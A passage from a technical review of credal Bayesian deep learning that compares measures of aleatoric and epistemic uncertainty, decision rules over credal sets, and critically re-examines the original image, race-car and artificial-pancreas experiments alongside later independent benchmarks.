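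The label "aleatoric" can also mislead, because the lowest entropy is the least randomness compatible with the credal set, not an estimate of how random the process is. If nothing is known about a coin, the set includes a distribution that makes heads certain and one that makes tails certain, so the lowest entropy is zero. The coin may still be fair, with one bit of entropy per toss.

### Volume and distance

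Ambiguity could also be measured by the volume of the credal set. Sale, Caprio and Hüllermeier (2023), in *Is the Volume of a Credal Set a Good Measure*, find that this works well for two classes, where the volume is the length of an interval. They advise against it for more classes, because small changes to a set's boundary can then change its volume a great deal. Moving every boundary point 10 percent closer to the center removes about 61 percent of the volume with ten classes, and more than 99.99 percent with a hundred. In CBDL, the volume can also be zero when the networks disagree. With three classes, two networks span a line, which has no area even if one is certain of "cat" and the other of "dog". With ten classes, any set spanned by fewer than ten networks has zero volume.

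The generalized Hartley measure extends the idea of counting how many outcomes remain possible. According to Chau and colleagues, it has all six properties they require of a measure of epistemic uncertainty, but computing it requires a sum over every group of classes. There are 1,023 such groups for ten classes and more than $10^{30}$ for a hundred. In its simplest form, their own measure, Maximum Mean Imprecision, is the largest gap between the upper and lower probability of any event. Computing it also generally requires checking every group, so they derive an upper bound that is quick to compute, which is one minus the sum of the classes' lower probabilities.

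For a set spanned by a finite number of networks, the exact value turns out to be cheap as well. González-García and colleagues build their measures on total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to any event. Epistemic uncertainty is half the greatest distance between two members, which is also half the Maximum Mean Imprecision. The greatest distance always occurs between two extreme elements, so four networks need only six comparisons. The other two measures are

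$$\text{total} = 1 - \max_y \underline{P}(y), \qquad \text{aleatoric for member } P = 1 - \max_y P(y)$$

The aleatoric measure is the chance that the best single guess is wrong if $P$ is correct. This chance can differ between members of a set, so González-García and colleagues report a range instead of one number. Total uncertainty is the worst-case chance of error for the label with the highest lower probability.

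In the earlier example with four networks and three classes, the probability of "cat" ranged from 0.40 to 0.70, and the lower probabilities of "dog" and "fox" were 0.20 and 0.10. Total uncertainty is 0.60, aleatoric uncertainty ranges from 0.30 to 0.60, and epistemic uncertainty is 0.15. Unlike the entropy difference, the epistemic measure depends on the set's extent but not its location. It is 0.05 for both narrow ranges in the table, and 0.20 and 0.40 for the two nested ones. Other distances can be used in the same framework. Some treat confusion between similar labels as a smaller disagreement, which would suit grades of disease severity.

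Nobody can observe the true uncertainty of a prediction, so researchers test these measures by discarding the most uncertain predictions and checking whether accuracy improves on the rest. González-García and colleagues score each measure by the area under the accuracy-rejection curve, which is roughly the average accuracy over all rejection rates. On the 59 datasets with at most ten classes, the scores for epistemic uncertainty were 86.8 for their distance measure, 87.1 for the Hartley measure and 79.5 for the entropy difference. The distance measure took 0.004 seconds per test set, compared with about 9 seconds for each of the others. On five datasets with more classes, it scored 89.8 against 84.5 for the entropy difference, and they report no Hartley result. Chau and colleagues had found the same order on image and tabular data, where Maximum Mean Imprecision performed close to the Hartley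 measure and better than the entropy difference.

The entropy difference is therefore a weak measure of epistemic uncertainty, but for total and aleatoric uncertainty, the entropy and distance scores were nearly identical. The aleatoric measures scored highest, at 89.2, so a user who only wants to avoid errors on ordinary inputs may gain little from separating out the epistemic part.

All of these epistemic measures depend on the extreme elements of the credal set, and one badly trained network can widen that set as much as a real gap in knowledge would. González-García and colleagues report such a case and attribute it to the inaccurate credal set, but they accept that their measures may be more sensitive to this inaccuracy than other measures are.

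### Regions that satisfy every member

Instead of a number, CBDL can return an imprecise highest density region, the smallest set of outputs to which every member gives at least a chosen probability. Caprio and colleagues illustrate it with three distributions over five outcomes:

| | Outcome 1 | Outcome 2 | Outcome 3 | Outcome 4 | Outcome 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $P_1$ | 0.70 | 0.25 | 0.03 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
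| $P_2$ | 0.60 | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| $P_3$ | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.15 | 0.025 | 0.025 |

Outcomes 1 and 2 have a combined probability of 0.95 under $P_1$ but only 0.80 under $P_2$ and $P_3$, so they are not enough for a 90 percent region. Adding outcome 3 raises the totals to 0.98, 0.90 and 0.95, so the region consists of the first three outcomes. Its probability is also at least 0.90 under every weighted average of the three distributions.

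In practice, CBDL finds each network's own highest density region and takes the union. The region is outcomes 1 and 2 for $P_1$ and outcomes 1 to 3 for the other two, so the union is correct here. The union always has at least the required probability, but it is not always the smallest region that does. For two normal predictions centered on −2 and +2 with standard deviation 1, the union of the 95 percent regions has a total length of 7.84. The single interval from −3.64 to 3.64 also has at least 95 percent probability under both predictions and is 7 percent shorter.

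Caprio and colleagues acknowledge that the union can be too large. They suggest a tighter region of outputs whose *lowest* density across the networks exceeds a threshold, but leave it to future work because it would take more computation. This gives the shorter interval in the normal example, but it is not always tighter. If two networks give cat, dog and fox the probabilities (0.98, 0.01, 0.01) and (0.01, 0.98, 0.01), the union at the 95 percent level is cat and dog. The lowest probability is 0.01 for all three labels, so the suggested region must also include fox.

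Every member of the set is guaranteed to give the region a probability of at least 95 percent, but the region may still contain fewer than 95 percent of actual outcomes. If the five outcomes in the table were equally common, the region of three would contain the correct one only 60 percent of the time. Conformal prediction, which sets the size of its regions using extra labeled examples, does guarantee a rate of correct coverage, provided new cases resemble those examples. Caprio and colleagues leave open which credal sets could offer the same guarantee.

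### Choosing an action

CBDL can return the label with the highest lower probability, which is cautious but can select a label that is not the most likely under any member. Suppose that two networks give cat, dog and fox the probabilities (0.65, 0.05, 0.30) and (0.05, 0.65, 0.30). Fox has the highest lower probability, 0.30, but under every weighted average of the two predictions, either cat or dog is more likely than fox. Choosing between cat and dog with a fair coin would be right with probability 0.35 whichever network is correct, compared with 0.30 for choosing fox.

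Two older rules may return several labels. Levi's E-admissibility keeps every label that is the most likely under at least one member. Walley's maximality drops a label only if some other label is more likely under every member. In the example with four networks, both rules return only "cat", because all four networks rank it first, while the 90 percent region contains all three labels. The region is meant to include the correct answer, whereas the rules list the defensible choices, so neither is a substitute for the other.

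Abstaining is another option. Caprio and colleagues propose an optional check that returns no region if the lowest entropy in the set exceeds a threshold, which the user could base on distributions common in the field. This catches inputs on which every network is uncertain, but it misses confident disagreement. When one network gave "cat" 0.95 and the other gave it 0.05, the lowest entropy was 0.29 bits, so a threshold of 0.5 bits would let the prediction through, although a check on total uncertainty would stop it.

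Löhr, Muschalik and colleagues (2026), in *Credal Machine Learning for Risk-Averse Decision Making*, point out that even a rule that considers every member still averages over outcomes, and may therefore accept a known but severe risk. They focus on conditional value-at-risk, the average loss in the worst share $\tau$ of cases, such as the worst 5 percent. Their rule reports the distribution

$$\tilde{p} = \arg\min_{p} \; \max_{q \in \mathcal{Q}} \; \mathbb{E}_{Y \sim q}\big[\max(\ell(p, Y) - v,\, 0)\big]$$

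Here $\mathcal{Q}$ is the credal set and $\ell(p, Y)$ is the loss from reporting $p$ when the outcome is $Y$. Only the part of a loss above the threshold $v$ counts. A program tries a range of values for $v$ on held-out data and keeps the one with the lowest tail loss.

Their example uses two classes with true probabilities 0.8 and 0.2. The loss is minus the natural logarithm of the probability reported for the correct class, and the threshold is 0.5. The best report is then about (0.61, 0.39). Raising the first probability above 0.61 has no benefit because the loss for that class is already below the threshold, while reporting 0.39 rather than 0.2 for the second class reduces the loss when that rarer class is correct. If the first class could instead have any probability from 0.5 to 0.9, the rule would report (0.5, 0.5) to guard against using the wrong distribution.

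When $\tau$ is 1, the threshold has no effect and the rule minimizes the worst expected loss. With logarithmic loss, its prediction is then the member with the highest entropy. CBDL's measure of total uncertainty, the highest entropy in the set, is therefore the smallest expected loss that a forecaster can guarantee against every member. Löhr and colleagues pair the rule with their own credal predictor, and in their tests it reduced severe losses with little drop in average performance.

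### The case for averaging

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imprecise Probabilities* compares a set of probability functions to a committee. Much of the disagreement between credal and hierarchical Bayesian methods is about whether to weight the committee's members. A hierarchical model takes a weighted average of them, so every action has a single expected loss and the user can choose the action with the lowest.

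Lassiter (2020), in *Representing credal imprecision*, argues that hierarchical models escape many of the classic objections to using a single distribution and automatically represent degrees of imprecision. He also calls dilation "intuitively bizarre", though he notes that other philosophers have made it more plausible.

Caprio and colleagues say that a single distribution generally captures only aleatoric uncertainty. The claim is true of a distribution over outputs but not of a distribution over parameters. In a footnote they exempt distributions over distributions, and they describe the idea that a posterior over weights captures epistemic uncertainty as somewhat agreeable. Their objection is that averaging removes this information from the prediction, but a program can measure it first, usually as mutual information. If $\theta_1, \dots, \theta_M$ are draws from the posterior and $P_m$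 is the prediction with weights $\theta_m$, it is approximately

$$H\Big(\frac{1}{M}\sum_m P_m\Big) - \frac{1}{M}\sum_m H(P_m)$$

This is how much we expect learning the correct weights to reduce uncertainty about the output. For the untossed bent coin with all biases equally plausible, it is 0.28 bits. After eight heads in ten tosses, it is 0.06 bits. For the coin that landed heads on half of ten thousand tosses, it is less than 0.0001 bits. A single distribution over the bias therefore clearly distinguishes ignorance from indifference.

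CBDL can miss this distinction because it averages each network's draws before it builds the predictive set. Suppose a designer describes the bent coin with several priors, all symmetric around 0.5. Every prior predicts heads with probability 0.5, so CBDL would report 1 bit of aleatoric uncertainty and no epistemic uncertainty. CBDL measures epistemic uncertainty as disagreement between networks, so it counts each network's uncertainty about its own weights as aleatoric, which more data supposedly cannot remove. A designer could fix this by also calculating mutual information within each network.

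Mutual information has its own weakness, because it depends on how much weight each network gets. If the two networks that disagree about cat and dog have equal weight, the mutual information between the choice of network and the label is 0.71 bits, the same as the credal measure. If one network has 99 percent of the weight, mutual information falls to 0.04 bits, while the credal measure stays at 0.71. The lower figure is better if the data really support that weighting, but it is misleading if the weights are arbitrary.

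Caprio and colleagues similarly argue in their reply to Lassiter that adding another level to a model does not remove the arbitrariness of a flat prior. For example, two standard priors for expressing ignorance about a coin are the Beta distributions with both parameters equal to 1 and with both equal to 1/2. After two heads in two tosses, the first gives heads a probability of 0.75 and the second 0.83. A credal set would include both predictions. Lassiter concedes in an endnote that one criticism of precise models "still hits home", namely that they commit a person to specific ways of learning that the evidence does not justify.

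The choice between the average and the worst case matters when they recommend different actions. Suppose that an error has a loss of 1 and referring a photograph to a person has a loss of 0.5. The equally weighted average of the four networks gives "cat" a probability of 0.55, so answering "cat" has an expected loss of 0.45 and is better than referring. The lower probability of "cat" is 0.40, so the worst-case expected loss of answering is 0.60 and a cautious user refers the photograph. Referring adds 0.05 to the expected loss if the average is right, while answering adds 0.10 if the most pessimistic network is right. Averaging is better when the designer has good reason to trust the weights, and the credal set offers some protection when the weights are little more than a guess.

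## The original experiments on credal Bayesian deep learning

Caprio and colleagues tested CBDL on image classification, predicting the paths of simulated race cars, and controlling a simulated artificial pancreas. In all three, the main baseline is the averaged ensemble, which merges the predictions of several BNNs into one distribution. The image tests also include a single BNN as a baseline.

### Four networks that differ by seed

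The image tests use four datasets with ten classes each: CIFAR-10, MNIST, Fashion-MNIST (small gray pictures of clothing) and SVHN (house numbers photographed from the street). For each dataset, Caprio and colleagues trained four BNNs by variational inference with independent Gaussians, all using a 20-layer image network called ResNet-20. The four had very similar accuracies, at 89 to 90 percent on CIFAR-10, 92 to 93 on Fashion-MNIST, 95 to 96 on SVHN and 98 to 99 on MNIST. The most accurate of the four served as the single BNN.

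The four networks differ only in their seed, the number that initializes the random number generator. Caprio and colleagues describe this as using different seeds on the prior, and count the result as four extreme priors and one likelihood. They give no centers or variances for these priors, so it is unclear whether the priors differ, or by how much. If the seed changed only the starting weights and the random draws during training, all four networks had the same prior. In that case, exact inference would have produced four identical posteriors, and any disagreement between the networks came from training runs that converged to different solutions.

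In either case, nobody chose these priors to express rival beliefs, unlike the priors in the paper's example, which have negative, zero and positive centers. The image tests are therefore mainly about how to summarize an ensemble of randomly varied BNNs. They provide little evidence about the situation where a designer is unsure which prior to use.

CBDL uses the lowest entropy among the four networks as its aleatoric score and the difference $D$ between the highest and lowest entropies as its epistemic score. For the single BNN, the aleatoric score is the average entropy of the predictions from individual draws of the weights, and the epistemic score is mutual information. The averaged ensemble uses the average of the networks' variances as its aleatoric score and the variance of their means as its epistemic score. These scores are on different scales, so the fair way to compare them is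 by how well each ranks the images.

### Rejecting uncertain predictions on corrupted images

The first test corrupts the test images with blur, fog, pixel noise and other distortions, at five levels of severity. There are 18 kinds of corruption for CIFAR-10 and SVHN and 15 for the other two datasets. Each method rejects its most uncertain predictions, and the score is the area under the accuracy-rejection curve. The averages over all severities were:

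| Dataset | Single BNN | Averaged ensemble | CBDL |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 0.732 | 0.882 | 0.881 |
| MNIST | 0.597 | 0.762 | 0.788 |
| Fashion-MNIST | 0.433 | 0.531 | 0.560 |
| SVHN | 0.627 | 0.697 | 0.695 |

CBDL and the averaged ensemble are practically tied on CIFAR-10 and SVHN, while CBDL leads by almost 0.03 on MNIST and Fashion-MNIST. Most of this lead comes from two of the 15 corruptions, fog and changed brightness. On MNIST, the area rises from 0.364 for the ensemble to 0.579 for CBDL with added fog, and from 0.803 to 0.904 with changed brightness. The increases on Fashion-MNIST are similar. Over the other 13 corruptions, CBDL's average lead is only about 0.01 on each dataset. Both methods still fail on Fashion-MNIST with fog, where even CBDL's area is just 0.312.

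It is hard to judge whether differences this small are reliable. Caprio and colleagues report a spread next to each corruption's average, but in every row the spread for the ensemble is identical to the one for the single BNN, almost certainly because of a copying error. For one corruption, the ensemble's average is 0.999 with a spread of 0.07, which is impossible for five scores that cannot exceed 1. They also report no results from training a second set of four networks.

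The single BNN's scores are also strange, but for a different reason. Rejecting predictions at random leaves accuracy unchanged on average, so the area should normally be at least as high as the network's plain accuracy. Zoom blur on SVHN barely changed the single BNN's uncertainty, which suggests that the images were still easy. The network classifies clean SVHN images with 96 percent accuracy, yet its area under zoom blur is 0.675, compared with 0.998 for both other methods. One possible cause is that the tested thresholds did not cover every rejection rate, which would leave part of the curve out of the area. Caprio and colleagues do not explain the gap, and until someone does, CBDL's large lead over the single BNN in this test should be treated as weak evidence that it performs better.

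### Recognizing images from another dataset

In the second test, networks trained on one dataset also receive images from the other three. A good epistemic score is higher for the unfamiliar images. The usual measure is the AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen unfamiliar image gets a higher score than a randomly chosen familiar one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect detection gives 1.

| Trained on | Unfamiliar images | CBDL, epistemic | Single BNN, epistemic | Single BNN, aleatoric | Averaged ensemble, aleatoric score reversed |
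|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | MNIST | 0.905 | 0.860 | 0.929 | 0.896 |
| CIFAR-10 | Fashion-MNIST | 0.920 | 0.808 | 0.937 | 0.907 |
| CIFAR-10 | SVHN | 0.851 | 0.826 | 0.909 | 0.883 |
| MNIST | CIFAR-10 | 0.930 | 0.835 | 0.882 | 0.960 |
| MNIST | Fashion-MNIST | 0.956 | 0.929 | 0.960 | 0.970 |
| MNIST | SVHN | 0.971 | 0.874 | 0.898 | 0.967 |
| Fashion-MNIST | CIFAR-10 | 0.933 | 0.703 | 0.770 | 0.879 |
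| Fashion-MNIST | MNIST | 0.925 | 0.962 | 0.933 | 0.915 |
| Fashion-MNIST | SVHN | 0.972 | 0.855 | 0.904 | 0.934 |
| SVHN | CIFAR-10 | 0.979 | 0.964 | 0.952 | 0.986 |
| SVHN | MNIST | 0.781 | 0.728 | 0.709 | 0.795 |
| SVHN | Fashion-MNIST | 0.967 | 0.921 | 0.917 | 0.970 |

CBDL beats the single BNN in 11 of the 12 pairings when both use their epistemic scores. But the single BNN often detects unfamiliar images better with its aleatoric score. If each method uses its better score, CBDL wins 7 of the 12. It also wins 7 if the single BNN always uses its aleatoric score, with an average AUROC of 0.92 against 0.89. CBDL is therefore somewhat better here, though it requires training four networks instead of one. When both methods use their aleatoric scores, CBDL wins only 2 pairings, both with networks trained on MNIST, although Caprio and colleagues write that CBDL wins when trained on Fashion-MNIST.

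The last column needs an explanation because the averaged ensemble appears to do badly in the original results. Its aleatoric score has AUROCs between 0.014 and 0.205, far below chance, and Caprio and colleagues call this behavior counterintuitive. But the score ranks images backwards so consistently that reversing its sign makes it a good detector, turning an AUROC of 0.014 into 0.986.

The definition of the score may be the cause. A class label has no obvious variance, so the program may have calculated the variance of the ten class probabilities. That variance is 0.09 when the network assigns all the probability to one class and 0 when it assigns the same probability to all ten, so it measures confidence. The reported averages fit this explanation because they are higher on familiar images (0.063 to 0.083) than on unfamiliar ones (0.033 to 0.056). With the score's sign reversed, the averaged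 ensemble has an average AUROC of 0.92, the same as CBDL's, and each method does better in 6 pairings. The test therefore provides little evidence that keeping the networks separate works better than merging them.

Detecting unfamiliar images is also an indirect test of epistemic uncertainty. *Efficient Credal Prediction through Decalibration* (2026) describes it as a commonly used proxy, and also evaluates credal predictions by their coverage and efficiency. Li and colleagues (2025), as cited in *Credal Machine Learning for Risk-Averse Decision Making*, raise the more basic objection that epistemic uncertainty in Bayesian and ensemble methods is about which label is correct, whereas detection is about whether the image came from a different source. A network can have good reasons to be confident about the label of an unfamiliar image. For example, a good MNIST classifier might correctly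 read a digit from SVHN.

### Aleatoric and epistemic scores on unfamiliar images

Caprio and colleagues also compare the average scores on familiar and unfamiliar images. CBDL's aleatoric score rises by a larger factor than its epistemic score in all 12 pairings. They present this consistency as a clear improvement over both baselines. The table gives the range over the three unfamiliar datasets.

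| Trained on | Aleatoric, familiar | Aleatoric, unfamiliar | Epistemic, familiar | Epistemic, unfamiliar |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 0.031 | 0.141–0.147 | 0.102 | 0.183–0.184 |
| MNIST | 0.057 | 0.167–0.187 | 0.188 | 0.162–0.190 |
| Fashion-MNIST | 0.029 | 0.104–0.182 | 0.121 | 0.165–0.218 |
| SVHN | 0.010 | 0.063–0.121 | 0.061 | 0.181–0.199 |

The pattern arises partly because the aleatoric scores start close to zero, where even a small increase multiplies them by a large factor. In absolute terms, the epistemic score rises more than the aleatoric score in 5 of the 12 pairings.

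The larger problem is that a rising aleatoric score is the wrong result for a method meant to separate aleatoric from epistemic uncertainty. A digit classifier is uncertain about a picture of a shirt because its training data contained no shirts. Training on labeled shirts would remove most of that uncertainty, so it is epistemic by the paper's definition.

CBDL counts the weight uncertainty within each network as aleatoric, as in the example of the untossed bent coin. If all four networks assign equal probability to the ten digits when shown the shirt, $D$ is zero, and CBDL classifies the uncertainty as purely aleatoric even though the image is unlike anything in the training data.

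The networks trained on MNIST come closest to this case, since their average epistemic score barely changes on two of the unfamiliar datasets and falls from 0.188 to 0.162 on Fashion-MNIST. Yet the AUROC for Fashion-MNIST is 0.956, which means that pictures of clothing nearly always scored higher than digits. The lower average and the high AUROC can both be right only if a small share of the digits had extremely high scores. That would be surprising for four networks with 98 to 99 percent accuracy, and Caprio and colleagues do not discuss the discrepancy.

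$D$ is also only the lower bound on CBDL's epistemic uncertainty, and the upper bound is about 0.6 higher according to the paper's figures. For the networks trained on CIFAR-10, the epistemic uncertainty of the full credal set is between about 0.10 and 0.70 on familiar images and between about 0.18 and 0.78 on unfamiliar ones. Because these ranges mostly overlap, the experiments show that $D$ is a useful score, but not that the epistemic uncertainty of the "infinite ensemble" increased.

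The detection results give some support for the separation. CBDL's epistemic score detects unfamiliar images better than its aleatoric score in all 12 pairings, so the two scores aren't interchangeable. Caprio and colleagues suggest that CBDL succeeds by registering disagreement between the networks. However, $D$ misses disagreement between equally confident networks, as in the cat-and-dog example.

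A direct test would change one kind of uncertainty without changing the other. Adding images that people label inconsistently should raise the aleatoric score, and removing most of the training data should raise the epistemic one. The corruption tests don't separate the two, since blur destroys information in an image and also makes it unfamiliar. On CIFAR-10 with heavy Gaussian noise, for example, the epistemic score rises from 0.102 to 0.176 and the aleatoric score from 0.031 to 0.102.

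### Predicting the path of a race car

The racing experiment uses F1Tenth-Gym, a simulator for small autonomous race cars. The networks use a car's recent positions, headings and speeds to predict a region for each of its next several states. The data come from cars that followed four different lines around one track: the center, the left side, the right side and the fastest racing line. In the familiar condition, training and test examples come from all four lines. In the unfamiliar condition, the networks train on the first three, and the racing line appears only in the test data. The networks again share one architecture and differ by seed.

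Caprio and colleagues measure coverage, the share of cases in which the region contains what the car actually did. One-step coverage counts each moment separately, while multi-step coverage requires the regions to contain the whole predicted stretch of the path.

| Condition | Coverage | Method | 90% level | 95% level | 99% level |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar | One-step | Averaged ensemble | 0.962 | 0.980 | 0.992 |
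| Familiar | One-step | CBDL | 0.992 | 0.995 | 0.997 |
| Familiar | Multi-step | Averaged ensemble | 0.638 | 0.826 | 0.937 |
| Familiar | Multi-step | CBDL | 0.914 | 0.948 | 0.979 |
| Unfamiliar | One-step | Averaged ensemble | 0.919 | 0.950 | 0.980 |
| Unfamiliar | One-step | CBDL | 0.979 | 0.988 | 0.995 |
| Unfamiliar | Multi-step | Averaged ensemble | 0.532 | 0.703 | 0.860 |
| Unfamiliar | Multi-step | CBDL | 0.825 | 0.884 | 0.943 |

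CBDL has higher coverage in every comparison, and the difference is large for whole paths. At the 90 percent level, the ensemble's regions missed part of the path in more than a third of familiar cases, while CBDL's did so in fewer than a tenth.

But any method can raise its coverage by producing larger regions, and Caprio and colleagues report no region sizes. A union of regions is always at least as large as each region in it. Caprio and colleagues also say that the union is broader than the averaged ensemble's region, which is true when the networks nearly agree but not in general. For the earlier pair of normal predictions centered on −2 and +2, the union is 7.8 units long in total, while the averaged ensemble's 95 percent interval is 11.8 units long.

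The table gives an idea of how much of CBDL's advantage could come from the size of its regions. On familiar lines, the ensemble's 99 percent regions have the same one-step coverage as CBDL's 90 percent regions, 0.992, and slightly higher multi-step coverage, 0.937 against 0.914. On the unfamiliar line, the ensemble's coverage is 0.980 for one step and 0.860 for multiple steps, against 0.979 and 0.825 for CBDL. A designer could therefore get at least the coverage of CBDL's 90 percent regions by using the averaged ensemble's 99 percent regions. For a normal distribution, each 99 percent interval is 57 percent wider than the 90 percent one. CBDL has a real advantage if its regions are smaller than these wider ensemble regions, but the ensemble is the better choice if they are larger.

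The results also show the limits of CBDL's guarantee, which applies to the members of the credal set and not to actual outcomes. On the unfamiliar line, multi-step coverage was below the stated level all three times. Caprio and colleagues observe that the training lines mostly ran parallel to the track, so the networks tended to predict straight paths where the cars turned. An error shared by all the networks is also present in the credal set they span.

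### Controlling an artificial pancreas

An artificial pancreas measures a diabetic patient's blood glucose and injects insulin automatically. This test uses a simulated patient. BNNs predict glucose from recent glucose and insulin values, and each method turns the predictions into an interval. Every five minutes, a controller searches for a sequence of doses that keeps the average prediction near 120 mg/dl and the ends of the interval away from dangerous levels, while using little insulin. It gives only the first dose before searching again.

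Caprio and colleagues trained very small networks with two hidden layers on 28,400 examples without meals, then gave the simulated patient meals during the test. In one version, the four networks had 10 units per layer and different seeds. In the other, the networks shared a seed but had 10, 20, 30 and 40 units per layer. The second version is the only experiment in the paper with more than one likelihood, and no experiment varies the priors and likelihoods together.

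The outcome is the share of time that glucose is below 70 or above 300 mg/dl. The table gives CBDL's reduction in this unsafe time relative to the averaged ensemble, so negative numbers mean CBDL did worse.

| Networks differ in | 90% level | 95% level | 99% level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seed | −5.8% | +5.5% | +0.6% |
| Architecture | −6.6% | +0.9% | +0.3% |

By these percentages, a patient who spent 60 minutes in the unsafe range under the ensemble would spend 63.5 minutes there under CBDL at the 90 percent level with varied seeds, and 56.7 minutes at the 95 percent level. Caprio and colleagues conclude that CBDL is preferable when the user needs a high level. But the gains do not grow steadily with the level, and they are close to zero at 99 percent. Three of the four positive results are below 1 percent, and both losses are around 6 percent. Caprio and colleagues do not report absolute times,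 error bars or the number of simulated patients, so the results could easily be noise.

Making the interval more cautious by widening it in both directions could push this controller's insulin dose either way, because raising the upper end increases the dose and lowering the lower end reduces it. The outcome measure is also lenient. A controller that kept a patient at 250 mg/dl all day would have no unsafe time, even though the normal range ends at 180.

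### Conflicts that the experiments leave out

In all of these experiments, the networks learn from one consistent body of data and are then tested on blurred pictures, a new racing line or an unannounced meal. This is a reasonable way to study unfamiliar inputs, but it does not require the posterior to combine conflicting sources of information.

The CBDL paper does not test its claim that credal sets widen when the prior and likelihood conflict, because none of its experiments uses priors deliberately set far from the values the data support. The small study by Marquardt and colleagues comes closer to such a test, although it lacks a control for the merged region.

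Caprio and colleagues also did not test the claim about training data from two distributions, and they did not train on contradictory data of any kind. A small test could use MNIST, with half of the training labels coming from a simulated annotator who swaps 4s and 9s. CBDL's estimate of epistemic uncertainty would probably be close to zero, as with the annotators who disagreed about cats and dogs.

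## Independent tests and cheaper ways to build credal predictions

Other researchers cannot repeat the original CBDL experiments exactly. *probly* reports that the CBDL paper lists no settings for its priors and links to an empty code repository. The CBDL paper gives variances in an example, but not for the networks in its experiments. The library's developers therefore rebuilt the method with their own priors, and two papers from 2026 give results for this version.

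### Credal BNNs rebuilt with ten priors

The rebuilt credal BNN consists of ten BNNs with the same architecture. On CIFAR-10, all ten priors are centered on zero and differ only in width. For each new image, the program averages 20 draws from each BNN and takes the convex hull of the ten averages. This version therefore tests a set of priors but not a set of likelihoods.

The ImageNet setup is less clear, because one passage in *probly* centers these priors on zero too, while the general recipe for BNNs on ImageNet centers them on the weights of an already trained network. In the second case, the same images would determine the center of the priors and later supply the likelihood. All ten priors would be centered on the same good solution and differ only in how tightly they concentrated around it.

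The table shows averages over three training runs. "Rejection" is the area under the accuracy-rejection curve when each method discards the images with the highest total uncertainty. The other columns give the AUROC for detecting unfamiliar images by epistemic uncertainty. "Near" images resemble the training data, such as CIFAR-100 photographs for a CIFAR-10 network, and "far" images include textures and, for CIFAR-10, handwritten digits. A deep ensemble averages the predictions of several ordinary networks, here ten.

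| Method | CIFAR-10, rejection | CIFAR-10, near | CIFAR-10, far | ImageNet, rejection | ImageNet, near | ImageNet, far |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One ordinary network | 0.993 | 0.872 | 0.912 | 0.927 | 0.777 | 0.779 |
| One BNN | 0.982 | 0.828 | 0.835 | 0.930 | 0.748 | 0.778 |
| Credal BNN | 0.988 | 0.872 | 0.898 | 0.934 | 0.800 | 0.823 |
| Deep ensemble | 0.997 | 0.901 | 0.928 | 0.935 | 0.783 | 0.820 |
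| Credal ensembling | 0.997 | 0.918 | 0.951 | 0.931 | 0.800 | 0.825 |
| Credal wrapper | 0.997 | 0.918 | 0.952 | 0.930 | 0.800 | 0.828 |
| Relative likelihood | 0.996 | 0.917 | 0.951 | 0.927 | 0.806 | 0.827 |
| Decalibration | 0.988 | 0.616 | 0.600 | 0.860 | 0.644 | 0.678 |
| Interval network | 0.988 | 0.753 | 0.812 | 0.921 | 0.754 | 0.755 |

The credal BNN beats the single BNN in every column. The gain could come from the different priors, from having ten networks instead of one, or from keeping their predictions separate. Training ten BNNs with the same prior would isolate the effect of the different priors, and averaging the predictions of the existing ten would isolate the effect of keeping them separate, but the benchmark includes neither comparison.

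The ten BNNs together do no better than one ordinary network on CIFAR-10, but they are among the best methods on ImageNet. This is probably because the ImageNet runs start from a trained network, whereas the CIFAR-10 BNNs are trained entirely by variational inference, which already makes a single BNN perform worse than the ordinary network.

In their October 2026 paper on risk-averse decisions, Löhr and colleagues used the same ten priors on CIFAR-10 and got similar results: an AUROC of 0.867 for CIFAR-100 and between 0.872 and 0.912 for four image sets less similar to CIFAR-10. All four researchers also worked on *probly* and used its code, so this is a repeat by the same group rather than a second reconstruction.

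Results were much worse in the medical tests by Löhr and colleagues. They trained networks on microscope images of blood cells and then added other kinds of medical images. The credal BNN's AUROC was 0.000 for retinal scans and 0.001 for breast ultrasound, which means that nearly every unfamiliar image got a lower epistemic uncertainty score than nearly every blood cell. Credal sets built from ten ordinary networks did little better, at 0.219 and 0.043. These methods all measure epistemic uncertainty by how much predictions differ, and networks trained on the same cells apparently made similar predictions for images they had no basis for classifying. When Löhr and colleagues corrupted the blood-cell images instead, accuracy fell sharply as the corruption increased, but the credal sets of the older methods, including the credal BNN, barely widened.

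### What the Bayesian training adds

Credal ensembling applies CBDL's prediction step to ordinary networks. It trains several networks from different random starting points and takes the convex hull of their predictions. Before taking the hull, a user can drop a chosen share of the networks, starting with those whose predictions are farthest from the average. This would protect the set against one badly trained network, but both 2026 papers keep all ten networks.

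The difference between this method and the credal BNN is a rough measure of what Bayesian training contributes. On CIFAR-10 the credal BNN does worse in all three columns, by 0.009 for rejection and about 0.05 for each kind of unfamiliar image. On ImageNet the two methods are nearly level, with the credal BNN ahead by 0.003 on rejection and behind by 0.002 on far images.

The credal BNN also takes more computation. It needs 200 forward passes for each new image, compared with 10 for ordinary networks. When Löhr and colleagues timed the methods on CIFAR-10, those that train ten ordinary networks took about ten times as long to train as their own single-network method, and the credal BNN took more than twenty times as long. The credal BNN was also the only method that needed more than a few seconds to produce credal sets for the 10,000 test images.

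Priors should matter most when data are scarce, so a fairer test might use fewer labels. The active-learning experiment in *probly* is close to such a test. Each method starts with 1,000 labeled CIFAR-10 images and, in each of nine rounds, adds labels for the 1,000 images with the most uncertain predictions. The average accuracy over the rounds was 81 percent for the credal BNN and 84 percent for credal ensembling. This measures accuracy more than the quality of the uncertainty estimates, but it gives no sign that the priors help with small samples.

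The ten prior widths are a guess by outsiders, and a designer with real knowledge of a problem might choose better priors. But on current evidence, there is little reason to build a credal set for an image classifier from BNNs.

### What the credal set adds

The credal wrapper, which Kaizheng Wang and colleagues presented at the ICLR conference in 2025, is even simpler. For each class, it takes the lowest and highest probability that any network in an ensemble gives. The credal set contains every distribution whose probabilities fall within these limits.

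In the earlier example with four networks, the limits are 0.40 to 0.70 for "cat", 0.20 to 0.40 for "dog" and 0.10 to 0.30 for "fox". The set contains the hull of the four predictions and some further distributions, such as (0.40, 0.40, 0.20). When a user needs a single prediction, the wrapper moves every class the same fraction $t$ of the way from its lower to its upper limit:

$$\tilde{p}(y) = \underline{P}(y) + t\,\big(\overline{P}(y) - \underline{P}(y)\big), \qquad t = \frac{1 - \sum_y \underline{P}(y)}{\sum_y \big(\overline{P}(y) - \underline{P}(y)\big)}$$

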